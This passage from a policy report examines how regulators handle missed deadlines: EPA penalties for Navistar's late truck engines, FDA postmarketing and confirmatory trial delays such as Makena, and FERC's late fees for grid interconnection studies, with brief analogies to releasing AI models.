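The rivals challenged that rule too, and on December 11, 2013, the D.C. Circuit struck it down. Judge Rogers (2013) wrote in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the EPA had changed its test for "substantial work" without warning. Under the old test, the EPA considered how much work makers *would* have to do, which made sense when it offered penalties before a standard took effect. This time it had offered the penalty two years after the standard took effect, when most makers had finished the work. The EPA's lawyer said that striking down the rule would do no harm, because Navistar's engines would comply by the beginning of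 2014. The rivals had also challenged the four certificates that allowed Navistar to sell its engines, but the D.C. Circuit (2013) noted in a related case that these had expired at the end of the 2012 model year.

Navistar was about four years late. It is unclear whether the penalty ended the delay, because the higher charge came after Navistar had announced its change of course. The interim charge may have helped, as may the shrinking supply of credits, the June ruling, and the EPA's doubts about an engine that Navistar had submitted as compliant.

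It is harder to judge whether Navistar deserved the option. Its rivals argued that it could have used their technology and had simply made a bad business decision. The EPA replied that its standard did not prescribe a technology, and that companies would be less willing to try new ones if a wrong choice could shut them out of the market. That is a good reason to tolerate an honest failure, but a weaker one for continuing to help after a rival's solution has worked for two years. Even then, a company that gives up its own design needs time to fit another. The EPA's case for a penalty was therefore better in September 2012, when Navistar was making that change, than it had been in January.

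### What Navistar told investors

Emissions law did not penalize Navistar for being wrong about when its engine would be ready. The EPA needed to know only whether each engine met the standard and, if not, whether the company had credits or would pay the fee. But Navistar had also been telling investors about its progress. On March 31, 2016, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices such statements, charged the company and its former chief executive, Daniel Ustian, with misleading investors.

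The SEC's order concerned statements from 2011 and 2012, according to NYU Law's *Navistar International Corporation*. The agency found that they had created the "misimpression" that certification was proceeding normally, when the company was having serious difficulties. It also alleged that Navistar, to reassure investors, had applied for certification of an engine it knew fell short, according to Overdrive's *Navistar pays $7.5 million to settle SEC accusations that it misled investors*. Navistar paid the $7.5 million without admitting or denying the charges. Ustian fought for nearly four years and then settled on the same terms, shortly before the SEC (2020) announced a $500,000 judgment against him. Half was a penalty and half repayment of gains, according to ForConstructionPros' *Former Navistar International CEO Ordered to Pay $500,000 for Misleading Investors*.

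Securities law can apply to a promised date because a statement about the future usually implies something about the present. A company that tells investors an engine is on its way to certification implies that it knows of no serious obstacle. If its managers do know of one, the statement can mislead even if the engine is eventually certified. A sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong is not fraud, so the SEC has reason to look for differences between what managers knew and what they said, which is the information a safety regulator most needs. The threat of an SEC case also gives managers a reason to disclose trouble early, when officials can still act on it.

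Securities enforcement is a poor substitute for safety enforcement, though. The case came about four years after the statements, too late to affect the engines. Because it protected people who bought Navistar's shares rather than people who breathed the exhaust, a company that warned its investors candidly could have gone on selling the same engines. The sum was also modest, since $7.5 million would have covered the penalties on fewer than 2,000 engines at the top rate for 2012.

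### A penalty of zero dollars

A charge also needs lasting political support, and Congress has eliminated the penalties for missing US fuel economy standards. Under a 1975 energy law, carmakers paid a civil penalty if their fleets fell short. By 2024 the rate was $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. A company that made 100,000 vehicles averaging one mile per gallon below the standard owed $17 million. Carmakers paid more than $1.1 billion for model years 2011 through 2020.

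Some automakers paid fuel economy penalties repeatedly. Just Auto reported that Stellantis, the parent of Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020, on top of about $400 million in earlier fines. The penalty was not based on rivals' compliance costs, so complying was not guaranteed to be cheaper than paying. A company that keeps paying has probably decided that complying is not cheaper.

On July 4, 2025, Congress cut the maximum penalty for missing fuel economy standards to $0.00 but left the standards in place. The road safety agency then told carmakers that they would face no fines going back to the 2022 model year, including for cars they had already sold, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Companies that had spent money to comply in those years got nothing back, and neither did Stellantis for its earlier fines. A company that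 put off compliance because it expected the penalties to end therefore did better than one that spent money to comply.

If there is a fair chance that lawmakers will cancel a penalty, even for past years, a company will give the penalty less weight than its official rate suggests. Outsiders should therefore put less trust in the company's promised date.

### When is paying better than a ban?

A penalty works best where officials would be unwilling to enforce a ban, as the EPA was with Chrysler in 1973. Charging Navistar $1,919 or $3,775 an engine was much easier than stopping its production. A modest penalty that a company expects to pay can influence it more than a ruinous one it expects officials to waive.

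The harm also has to be limited and easy to measure. An extra 0.30 grams of nitrogen oxides is bad for people's lungs, but each engine adds only a little, and the upper limit caps the amount. The fee goes to the government and does not clean the air. Because it depends on the cost of compliance, it can be fair to rivals and still be far below the harm to the public. The EPA could not estimate how much extra pollution the 2012 penalties would cause. Allowing this for a fee is tolerable when the result is a few years of somewhat dirtier trucks, but it would be reckless for a product that could cause a disaster, as some AI models might.

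The fee system is much easier to run when at least one company has met the standard. The regulator can base the fee on that company's costs, and its success shows that the standard is possible. If every company is late, the regulator has to rely on the companies' own estimates, and there is no compliant rival to complain that the fee is too low.

A penalty becomes a licence to delay when companies can plan around it. Caterpillar, another engine maker, argued in 2002 that penalties were meant to let a company weigh the cost of complying against the cost of paying. The EPA recounts that a federal judge rejected this argument because companies could then "calibrate the intensity of their compliance efforts" to the charge. The judge wanted penalties reserved for a company that had "made every effort to comply". That condition is sensible but hard to check from outside. Since 2016, the EPA's own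 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations have allowed the agency to presume that a failure is technological when it is unsure. The size of the charge and its yearly increase therefore matter more than the test of effort.

In July 2026, less than six months before stricter nitrogen oxide limits for 2027 engines were due, the EPA again proposed penalties, which makers "who need additional time" could pay instead of meeting the limits on time. It also proposed shortening the emissions warranties required by the 2027 rules and waiting until 2030 to make engines meet the limits over a longer working life, according to an EPA fact sheet. Yet the agency believes most makers had already planned engines that meet the 2027 limits, according to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-Era Heavy-Duty Truck Rules*. The California Attorney General (2026), in joint comments with other states and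 cities, objected that the EPA had not assessed the health effects of the extra pollution. Fleets were still waiting for a final rule in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

The proposal probably came too late to slow much work on the 2027 engines. The larger risk is to the next standard, because a maker that has seen the EPA soften its rules just before a deadline has less reason to be ready for the following one.

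## How often do the studies promised at drug approval arrive on time?

Drug companies, like makers of truck engines, can start selling a product before finishing the work that regulators want. They pay no fee for this, but they agree with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a study and a due date.

Regulators have good reasons to let companies finish some studies after approval. Trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare side effects. A drug may be ready for adults years before anyone has tested it on children. And a patient with a fatal cancer may reasonably want a drug that shrinks tumors without waiting for proof that it prolongs life.

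The FDA calls a study a postmarketing requirement if the law obliges the company to do it after approval. Most requirements concern safety or the drug's effects on children. A postmarketing commitment is a study the company agrees to in writing although no law requires it.

Some requirements come with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For example, the share of patients whose tumors shrink may be used to predict longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the benefit is real. The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, a small share of all approvals, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

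### When does the FDA call a study delayed?

Each study has a schedule with dates for the final plan, the end of the study and the final report. The company reports on the study's progress at least once a year, and the FDA gives the study one of seven labels. The table uses the definitions in the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024.

| Label | Meaning | Counted as |
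|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not started, and the planned start date has not passed | On schedule |
| Ongoing | Running on time or early | On schedule |
| Submitted | The FDA has the final report but has not yet closed the case | On schedule |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | Off schedule |
| Terminated | Stopped early, with no final report | Off schedule |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has accepted the final report | Closed |
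| Released | The FDA has excused the company from the study | Closed |

A study counts as delayed if it falls behind its original schedule, even if patients enroll slowly and the FDA agrees that the company needs more time. A company therefore cannot improve its record by negotiating a later date, which makes these figures more useful than most official statistics on deadlines.

Studies in children are an exception. When the FDA extends the deadline for one, the new date replaces the original, so a study that was years late counts as on schedule again. Any study also counts as on schedule while the FDA reviews its final report, however late the report was.

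### Seventy percent on schedule

On September 30, 2024, the last day of the fiscal year, 1,147 of the 1,636 open requirements were on schedule, or 70 percent. So were 307 of the 386 open commitments, or 80 percent. (The FDA did not announce these figures until April 2026.)

The 70 percent is less impressive than it looks, because 616 of the 1,147 requirements on schedule were pending, meaning that their studies had not started and were not yet due to start. Of the other 1,020 requirements, 489 (48 percent) were off schedule. A few of the pending studies may never begin, because they concern drugs that companies can test on people only in an emergency. The FDA approved these drugs on animal evidence because human trials would be unethical or impractical.

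| Type of requirement | On schedule | Off schedule | Share off schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 667 | 218 | 25% |
| Children | 368 | 252 | 41% |
| Accelerated approval | 94 | 19 | 17% |
| Animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,147 | 489 | 30% |

The FDA also depends on companies to tell it how the studies are going. Of 750 annual status reports due in fiscal 2024, 101 did not arrive during the year. When a report is missing, the agency uses the latest information it has.

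Even with perfect information, a count of open studies is a poor measure of how often companies meet their deadlines. Suppose companies promise 100 studies every year, all due in four years, and half arrive on time and half two years late. At any moment, 400 studies are not yet due and 100 are overdue, so 80 percent of open studies are on schedule even though companies miss half their deadlines.

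The count can also overstate delays, because a study that is ten years late appears in ten annual counts, while a punctual one drops out as soon as the FDA closes it. For this reason, and because new studies keep being added, the FDA warns against comparing the on-schedule share from one year to the next.

### Following the studies from 2018

It is better to follow all the promises made in one period, called a cohort, until the company keeps, breaks or drops each one. The FDA created 316 requirements in fiscal 2018. The table shows their status at two points a year apart. The earlier figures come from the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2023. The last column covers the 100 voluntary commitments from fiscal 2018.

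| Status | Requirements, September 2023 | Requirements, September 2024 | Commitments, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 101 | 112 | 69 |
| Released | 54 | 64 | 13 |
| Submitted | 18 | 19 | 6 |
| Delayed | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| Ongoing | 46 | 33 | 2 |
| Pending | 22 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 316 | 316 | 100 |

Six to seven years after the FDA created these requirements, companies had fulfilled 35 percent of them, 24 percent were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 20 percent. In the last of those years, the number fulfilled rose by 11 and the number released rose by 10.

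A release counts against the delivery probability because the public does not get the answer it was waiting for. This holds even when the release is sensible, as when the company has withdrawn the drug or the study has become impossible or pointless. Sometimes the FDA releases a company and then issues a revised requirement, as it did 19 times in fiscal 2024. This closes the old promise and starts a new one with a new date.

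Companies had fulfilled 69 percent of their voluntary commitments from 2018, about twice the share for requirements. This doesn't show that voluntary promises are more reliable, because companies can refuse to commit to difficult studies, and many of the requirements are for studies in children, which are often deliberately scheduled to start late.

One cohort is also weak evidence for a forecast. When the requirements from fiscal 2017 were the same age, companies had fulfilled 51 percent of them, and only 12 percent were delayed. The covid pandemic, which disrupted many trials, may explain part of the difference.

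Most promised studies eventually arrive. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to review every study then open, and the agency has tracked the same group ever since. According to the FDA report *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, companies had fulfilled 72 percent of the drug center's 1,553 studies by the end of 2024. The FDA had released companies from another 26 percent, and 28 studies were still open after more than 17 years. This group probably makes companies look slower than they are, because it excludes the quickest studies, which they had already finished before 2007.

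The first review also found that the FDA's records were unreliable. The agency had listed 63 percent of the studies as pending, but outside consultants checked the files and reduced that to 14 percent, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. The share counted as delayed rose from 7 to 15 percent, but companies had also submitted many more final reports than the agency had recorded.

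### How late is late?

The FDA's cohort tables give the share of studies that arrive but not how late they are. Researchers have had to work that out study by study, and the results are worst for pediatric studies. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed those required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2024, 222 had passed their original due dates. Companies had completed 122 of those (55 percent), but only 54 (24 percent) on time.

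In 126 cases, the FDA had extended the deadline or replaced the study with a later one, which added 2.9 years on average. The agency measures delays from the extended date, so its own figures look much better. In September 2024, it listed 59 percent of open requirements for studies in children as on schedule.

Confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals have a better record, though not a good one. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reviewed all 278 accelerated approvals up to 2021. It found that 104 still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The 35 were about 20 months overdue on average, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag*, and four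 were between five and nearly twelve years late. HHS OIG estimated that the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs involved.

The inspector general's figure of one in three is a share of the trials still open, so it leaves out trials that finished late and includes many that were not yet due. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) avoids both problems by covering trials that had finished or come due by September 2021. Of 100 such trials, 54 were late.

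Of those 54 studies, 27 closed a median of one year after the deadline, either because the company finished the study or because the FDA no longer required it. Another 24 were still unfinished and already a median of 1.8 years overdue. Treating one year as the typical delay would leave out these longer delays.

Releasing companies from their obligations can also distort the average delay. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined 17 uses of cancer drugs for which the FDA had required or requested further clinical studies. The median delay was zero months, but companies had met all their obligations on time for only five of the 17 uses. The median included five cases in which the FDA had released the company and treated the obligation as fulfilled on time. In the same comparison, the median delay under European regulators was ten months.

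### Makena

The FDA granted accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a spontaneous preterm birth. The drug was meant to make another less likely, and its maker, AMAG Pharmaceuticals, had to run a trial to confirm for the FDA that it did.

AMAG finished the trial 64 months late, according to MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial*. The trial showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*. On April 6, 2023, the FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions.

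Makena had been on the market for more than 12 years when the FDA withdrew it. The late trial accounts for more than five of those years, and the dispute over withdrawal took another two and a half, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023). Some of the dispute was unavoidable, since a company deserves a chance to defend its product. But a regulator who accepts a date for a study should also allow for the time it would take to withdraw the product if the study fails.

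### Are there good excuses?

Companies often have trouble finishing these trials. BioPharma Dive reported that the inspector general's review attributed much of the delay to changes in the standard treatment and in who owned the drugs. If doctors adopt a better treatment partway through a trial, the company may be comparing its drug with an outdated treatment.

Trouble enrolling patients is perhaps the most common excuse for late studies. Some diseases affect few people, and parents may hesitate to enter a child in a trial. Recruiting also gets harder once a drug is on sale, because patients who can get it from a doctor have little reason to risk being put in the comparison group.

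McGonigle and colleagues found that companies finished 22 of 61 pediatric studies of anti-infective drugs on time, but only 4 of 37 for drugs that treat digestive and metabolic conditions. One possible reason for the gap is that several companies working on the same disease compete for the same few children. However, the researchers found no significant differences in completion between age groups, although one might expect babies to be much harder to recruit than teenagers.

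Slow enrollment is also fairly predictable. Companies and the FDA had allowed an average of 5.6 years for the pediatric studies, presumably because they knew that recruiting children takes time. If the schedule already allowed for slow recruitment, then slow recruitment is a weaker excuse for missing the deadline. The FDA's public explanations are often too vague to settle the matter, such as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management".

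The data on rare diseases are mixed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that went from accelerated to full approval. The median time to full approval was 3.4 years for drugs with the FDA's orphan designation, which is for rare diseases, and 2.6 years for the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

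Deshmukh and colleagues found that 15 of 16 trials outside cancer were late, compared with 46 percent of cancer trials. Of those 16 trials, 14 were in hematology, where companies had a median of 2.5 years to finish, compared with 3.5 years for cancer. Unusual diseases may have caused some of the delays, but some of the deadlines may also have been too tight.

A company can avoid missing a deadline by asking for more time at the start. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that the FDA gave 34 percent of confirmatory trials more than five years. A trial that meets a long deadline counts as on time, even though patients wait just as long for its results as they would if it had missed a shorter one.

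According to Tibau and colleagues, accelerated approval has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner than the ordinary route would have. That is a long time for someone with advanced cancer, so patients who want a drug now have a good case for selling it before the trial ends. But this doesn't justify finishing the trial late.

Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs that went on to show a survival benefit reached full approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for those that did not. Drugs that had looked weak at accelerated approval also took longer. By August 2024, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30 of the 166 drug uses in the cohort, including those that never got full approval, after a median of 3.8 years.

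The same pattern appears in children's medicine. Adding an approval for children to a drug's label took an average of 5.7 years, but adding a warning that the drug was unsafe or did not work in children took 8.3 years. Only seven drugs got such a warning, so the second figure is rough.

One explanation is that companies hurry when they expect good results. A company whose drug is already selling has little to gain from a trial that might end those sales. A more innocent explanation is that a weak effect takes more patients and more time to detect. In either case, a missed date is a reason to expect a worse result as well as a longer wait.

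### What can the FDA do to a late company?

The FDA can fine companies that have no good cause for falling behind on required safety studies in adults. As of late 2025, the law barred it from fining companies for late studies in children, although members of Congress had introduced bills in 2023 and 2024 to change that.

For children's studies, the FDA can send a noncompliance letter, but only after the company has missed the final deadline. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, found 65 delayed studies among those required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019, and the FDA had sent letters about nine of them. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The FDA probably wrote about some of the worst cases, so this doesn't prove that letters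 are useless, but they did not get most of these companies to finish.

The FDA can also withdraw an accelerated approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. But according to *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, an analysis of approvals from 1992 to 2025, manufacturers requested 92 percent of withdrawals themselves. Only 3 percent of all accelerated approvals ended because no one ran the trial.

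Officials have a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a drug whose trial is late. Nobody knows yet whether the drug works, so withdrawing it might take an effective treatment away from dying patients. The EPA spared Chrysler in 1973 for a similar reason.

### Making companies start first

In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to refuse accelerated approval until a drug's confirmatory trial is underway, or to require the trial to start within a set time after approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, Congress acted after learning that some companies had not enrolled any patients, or even finished planning the trial, more than a year after approval. The same law requires companies to report on these trials every six months and clarifies how the FDA can withdraw a drug.

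This rule is a gate, because it bars a company from selling the drug until it shows that the trial is actually under way, which is a form of readiness evidence. Requiring a finished trial would defeat the purpose of accelerated approval. Starting early also deals with the best excuse for delay, because the company can recruit patients while the trial is still their main way to get the drug. A similar check of progress could come before the release of an AI model.

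Good evidence supported the idea. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for those whose trial had not started. The corresponding averages in the FDA's own cancer data were 3 and 4.9 years, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

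Part of this gap exists because some trials start earlier. A trial that starts two years before approval should finish two years sooner than an equally long trial that starts at approval. Companies that start early may also have more money or more confidence in their drugs. So the rule might not make trials faster, but it could still shorten the time patients spend taking an unproven drug.

The rule can also delay patients' access to a useful drug. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* describes an application that the FDA turned down because the company was still testing doses and had not begun enrolling patients in the confirmatory part of its trial. Patients with that disease could already get other drugs through accelerated approval, so the FDA could refuse this one much more easily than it could refuse the only treatment for a fatal disease.

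### Are the trials finishing sooner now?

Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials earlier, but early starts were already common before the new law. Of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory trials that were underway or complete, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. Of the cancer drugs that Tibau and colleagues studied, nearly all approved before the law, 79 percent had a trial running at approval. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cancer group leaves out drugs that failed or are still waiting.

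There is less evidence that companies are finishing earlier. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* reported a median time to full approval of 45.9 months for 1992 to 2014 and 33.6 months for 2015 to 2025. But these medians include only drugs that have already received full approval. A drug that got accelerated approval in 2022 is counted only if its trial went quickly, and the later median will rise as the slower trials finish.

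For drugs that received accelerated approval between 2021 and 2025, companies expect to complete the promised trials a median of 47.4 months after approval. Even if every company meets its date, that wait will be at least as long as the older drugs took to win full approval.

There may have been some progress. By the FDA's figures, the share of open accelerated approval requirements that were off schedule fell from 23 percent in September 2023 to 17 percent a year later. But the agency warns against this kind of comparison, and the number of late requirements fell only from 25 to 19. It will take several more years to see whether drugs approved since the reform meet their original dates more than 46 percent of the time, the rate Deshmukh and colleagues found before the reform.

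Companies may also respond to the stricter rule by avoiding accelerated approval. A study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 raised the concern that the pathway is now underused, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. It also found that more approvals now rest on trials without a comparison group and on whether tumors shrink. If the FDA gives such drugs regular approval instead, the accelerated approval rules will not require a confirmatory trial or set a deadline for one.

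## Do automatic late fees make grid operators keep their study deadlines?

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the US high-voltage grid, introduced automatic late fees in 2023 for the studies that power plants need before they can connect. Whoever runs a late study owes a preset sum for each day past the deadline, even if no one has proved fault, and has to ask to be excused. The FDA, by contrast, has to decide whether a drug company had a good excuse before fining it for a late study.

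A new power plant can overload nearby lines, so the local utility or a regional grid operator has to study whether the grid can carry the plant's output safely and what upgrades that would require. A regional grid operator is usually a nonprofit that runs the grid for many utilities. FERC calls both kinds of organization transmission providers. The plant's developer pays for the study and often for the upgrades.

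Unlike the carmakers and drug companies, which were late with work on their own products, a transmission provider is late with work for a developer, which cannot switch to a faster provider.

### "Reasonable efforts"

When FERC issued Order 2003 in 2003, providers studied projects one at a time, in order of arrival. The order gave them 45 days for a first feasibility study, 60 days to study a plant's effect on the wider system, and 90 to 180 days for a facilities study, which works out the equipment needed. But providers only had to make "reasonable efforts" to meet these deadlines, meaning roughly the efforts they would make to protect their own interests, and FERC set no penalty for missing them.

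Over two decades, FERC never found that a provider had failed to make reasonable efforts, according to developers' comments quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Advanced Energy United v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026). However, a developer that missed one of its own deadlines could lose its place in the queue and much of the money it had invested.

Some companies urged FERC to adopt firm deadlines in 2018. FERC thought there was too little evidence to justify them, so Order 845 only required providers to report their delays. Those reports soon provided the evidence. Providers completed 2,179 studies in 2022, and 68 percent of them were late, according to FERC's *Improvements to Generator Interconnection Procedures and Agreements* (2024). Another 2,544 studies were unfinished and overdue at the end of the year. So about 85 percent of the studies that were completed in 2022 or overdue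 at the end of it had missed their deadlines.

That percentage is a little unfair, because 2,211 of the overdue studies belonged to PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern US that was changing its whole study process at the time. When FERC later left out PJM and another operator in transition, three of the remaining four regional operators still had overdue studies.

Reporting did not stop the delays. In a 2023 statement posted by the R Street Institute, a FERC commissioner conceded that the problem had "gotten far worse" since Order 845. Reporting may still have helped, since by the end of 2022 the queues held more than four times as much capacity as in 2010. But providers paid no penalty for the late studies they reported.

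### How the fees work

Under Order 2023, providers study projects in groups called clusters instead of one at a time, and the standard deadline for a cluster study is 150 days. If a provider has to restudy the cluster, for example because a large project has dropped out, it gets another 150 days. FERC found that providers already took less than 150 days on average for comparable studies, so the deadline was much less ambitious than the 1975 emissions limits.

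The daily fee depends on the type of study. The last column shows what a provider would owe for one study delivered 60 business days late, before any cap.

| Type of study | Fee per business day | Fee for 60 business days |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster study | $1,000 | $50,000 to $60,000 |
| Repeat of a cluster study | $2,000 | $100,000 to $120,000 |
| Effects on a neighboring grid | $2,000 | $100,000 to $120,000 |
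| Facilities study | $2,500 | $125,000 to $150,000 |

Providers have ten business days of grace after each deadline, or 30 if every developer in the study agrees. The lower figures exclude fees for the ten days, and the higher ones include them if the provider overruns the grace period. Fees are higher for later studies because developers have more at stake by then and providers usually have fewer projects left to study.

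The late fee goes to the developers still waiting for the study, divided equally among their requests. The total cannot exceed their study deposits. A provider can ask FERC to cancel the fee for "good cause", such as late results from a neighboring grid, and it owes nothing while FERC considers the appeal. FERC may also consider what the provider did to limit the delay.

No provider owes fees until the third round of studies after FERC approves its plan for complying with the order. This delay gives providers time to hire staff and clear old work, but it also keeps the fees from having much direct effect for years.

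### Deposits and fines for developers

Developers cause delays too. Many have entered the queue with projects they were unlikely to build, and more than 70 percent of requests made from 2000 to 2017 were eventually withdrawn. When one project leaves, the provider may have to redo the study for the remaining projects, whose developers may then face higher bills and leave as well.

FERC's Order 2023 therefore made it more expensive to join the queue and to withdraw from it late. A developer must generally show that it controls 90 percent of its site when it applies, and all of it by the time it signs up for the facilities study. A lease or a deed counts as evidence of readiness. The developer of a 250-megawatt plant must also pay $755,000 at the start: a $5,000 application fee, a $250,000 study deposit and a $500,000 deposit to show that it is serious.

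A developer that withdraws may have to pay a fine if its departure raises costs or causes delays for others, and the fine rises as the project advances. There are exceptions for unexpected setbacks. Between the last cluster study and the facilities study, for example, a developer can leave without a fine if its estimated upgrade costs have more than doubled.

Clean energy companies argued that this threshold was too high, and some wanted it set at a 50 percent increase. Their objection was reasonable, because few businesses would go ahead with a purchase after its price rose by 90 percent. FERC replied that late withdrawals do the most damage. In its example, a single late withdrawal shifted $9 million in costs onto the remaining projects, even after they received their share of the fine.

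### Is $60,000 a lot?

The fee for a late cluster study is tiny compared with the harm the delay causes. PJM recently studied 306 projects in one cluster. If that study had been 60 business days late under the standard fees, PJM would have owed at most $60,000, or about $196 per project.

Suppose one of those projects was a 250-megawatt plant whose developer had borrowed the full $755,000 at 8 percent interest. Twelve more weeks of interest would cost about $14,000, roughly 70 times the project's $196 share of the fee. If the delay also made the plant open 12 weeks later, about $5 million in revenue would be postponed, assuming the plant ran at a quarter of its capacity on average and sold power at $40 per megawatt-hour. The developer would eventually earn most of that, but losing even a small part of it would cost far more than $196.

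Facilities studies are different because providers do them for individual projects or upgrades, and FERC charges the fee per study, according to LexBlog. In the second phase of the same cluster, 204 projects had facilities studies. If all 204 had been 60 business days late, the standard fees would have totaled $25 million to $31 million before any caps. Providers therefore have much more reason to hurry the later studies than the first one, even though everyone in the cluster is waiting for it.

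The caps matter mostly for small projects. According to Pierce Atwood's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*, the study deposit for a project of between 20 and 80 megawatts is $35,000 plus $1,000 per megawatt. For a 50-megawatt project that is $85,000, so the fee for a late facilities study would stop growing after 34 charged days. A cluster of 20 large projects would have paid $5 million in deposits, so the fee for a late cluster study, at $1,000 a day, would take about 20 years to reach the cap.

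FERC knew that the fees were lower than developers' losses from delays. It first proposed $500 a day, which would have come to only $63,000 for a cluster study six months late. It decided this was too little to make a provider hire people or buy software, so it doubled the rate to $1,000 for cluster studies and set higher rates for other studies. But it rejected fees closer to developers' losses as "overly punitive". A cluster study a full year late now costs the provider about $250,000, which might pay for one or two engineers.

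### Why the court allowed it

Transmission providers challenged the fees, arguing that they were civil penalties, which FERC can impose only under a different part of the law, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The D.C. Circuit upheld the whole order on July 31, 2026.

The judges compared the late fee with the payment that the Supreme Court had found to be a penalty in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017). That payment was for breaking a public law, was meant to punish, and went to the government. The judges found that the late fee was not a penalty, because it goes to the developers who paid for the study and a provider can owe it without having broken any law. They did not need to decide whether FERC meant to punish anyone. They saw the fee as a partial refund for a service that had lost some of its value by arriving late. The refund did not have to match each developer's loss, and the judges thought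 it was probably too small to do so.

The providers also objected that they would have to pay for delays they could not control, such as those caused by developers dropping out or neighboring grids sending results late. FERC had accepted that such delays happen, which is partly why it fined developers for withdrawing and let providers appeal. But providers decide how many people work on a study and what software to use, and they can remove developers who miss their own deadlines. The judges wrote that it "defies credulity" to suggest that providers are not even partly responsible for delays in their own studies.

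The provider knows the most about what caused a delay, which is a good reason to make it explain. It is less clear how much of the delay providers could prevent. The fees will also depend on how readily FERC accepts excuses. FERC never found a breach of "reasonable efforts" in 20 years, so it may be lenient in judging "good cause".

Another worry was that providers would rush studies to avoid the fees. FERC replied that providers could hire more staff instead, and the providers denied that they would knowingly sacrifice reliability. But an overworked engineer can still miss a problem. The fee depends only on the date, so a provider that delivers a poor study on time pays nothing.

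The fees may also be a weak incentive for regional operators. A utility generally cannot recover a late fee by raising its rates, so its shareholders may have to pay, but most regional operators have no shareholders. New York's operator objected in its request for a rehearing that it could pay only with money from customers (NYISO (2023)). FERC lets such operators propose ways to recover the cost, including through charges on the companies that use their markets. An operator that can pass the fee on has little financial reason to hurry, though its managers may still want to avoid the embarrassment. If a member utility does the study, the utility pays the fee, which preserves more of the incentive.

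### Are the studies arriving on time?

By the time of the court's decision, no provider had been charged a late fee. The best evidence so far comes from PJM, which studies each cluster in three phases. In 2025, FERC let it keep this arrangement, with its own deadline for each phase. The table compares those deadlines with the average times in PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026).

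| Phase | Deadline | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days | 120 days (306 projects) | 117 days (450 projects) |
| 2 | 180 days | 183 days (216 projects) | 185 days (270 projects) |
| 3 | 180 days | 152 days (130 projects) | Not finished |

On average, PJM finished its studies on time in three of the five completed phases and three to five days late in the other two. Those delays were within the grace period, and the record is a large improvement for an operator that had more than 2,000 overdue studies at the end of 2022.

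The fees probably did little to speed PJM up. FERC had approved PJM's new process in November 2022, eight months before Order 2023, and PJM (2023) cited that reform when it asked FERC to reconsider parts of the order. PJM may have worked faster because it expected fees later, but a simpler explanation is that it studied projects in groups and gave weak ones a chance to leave between phases. More than half of the projects in the first cluster were gone by phase 3.

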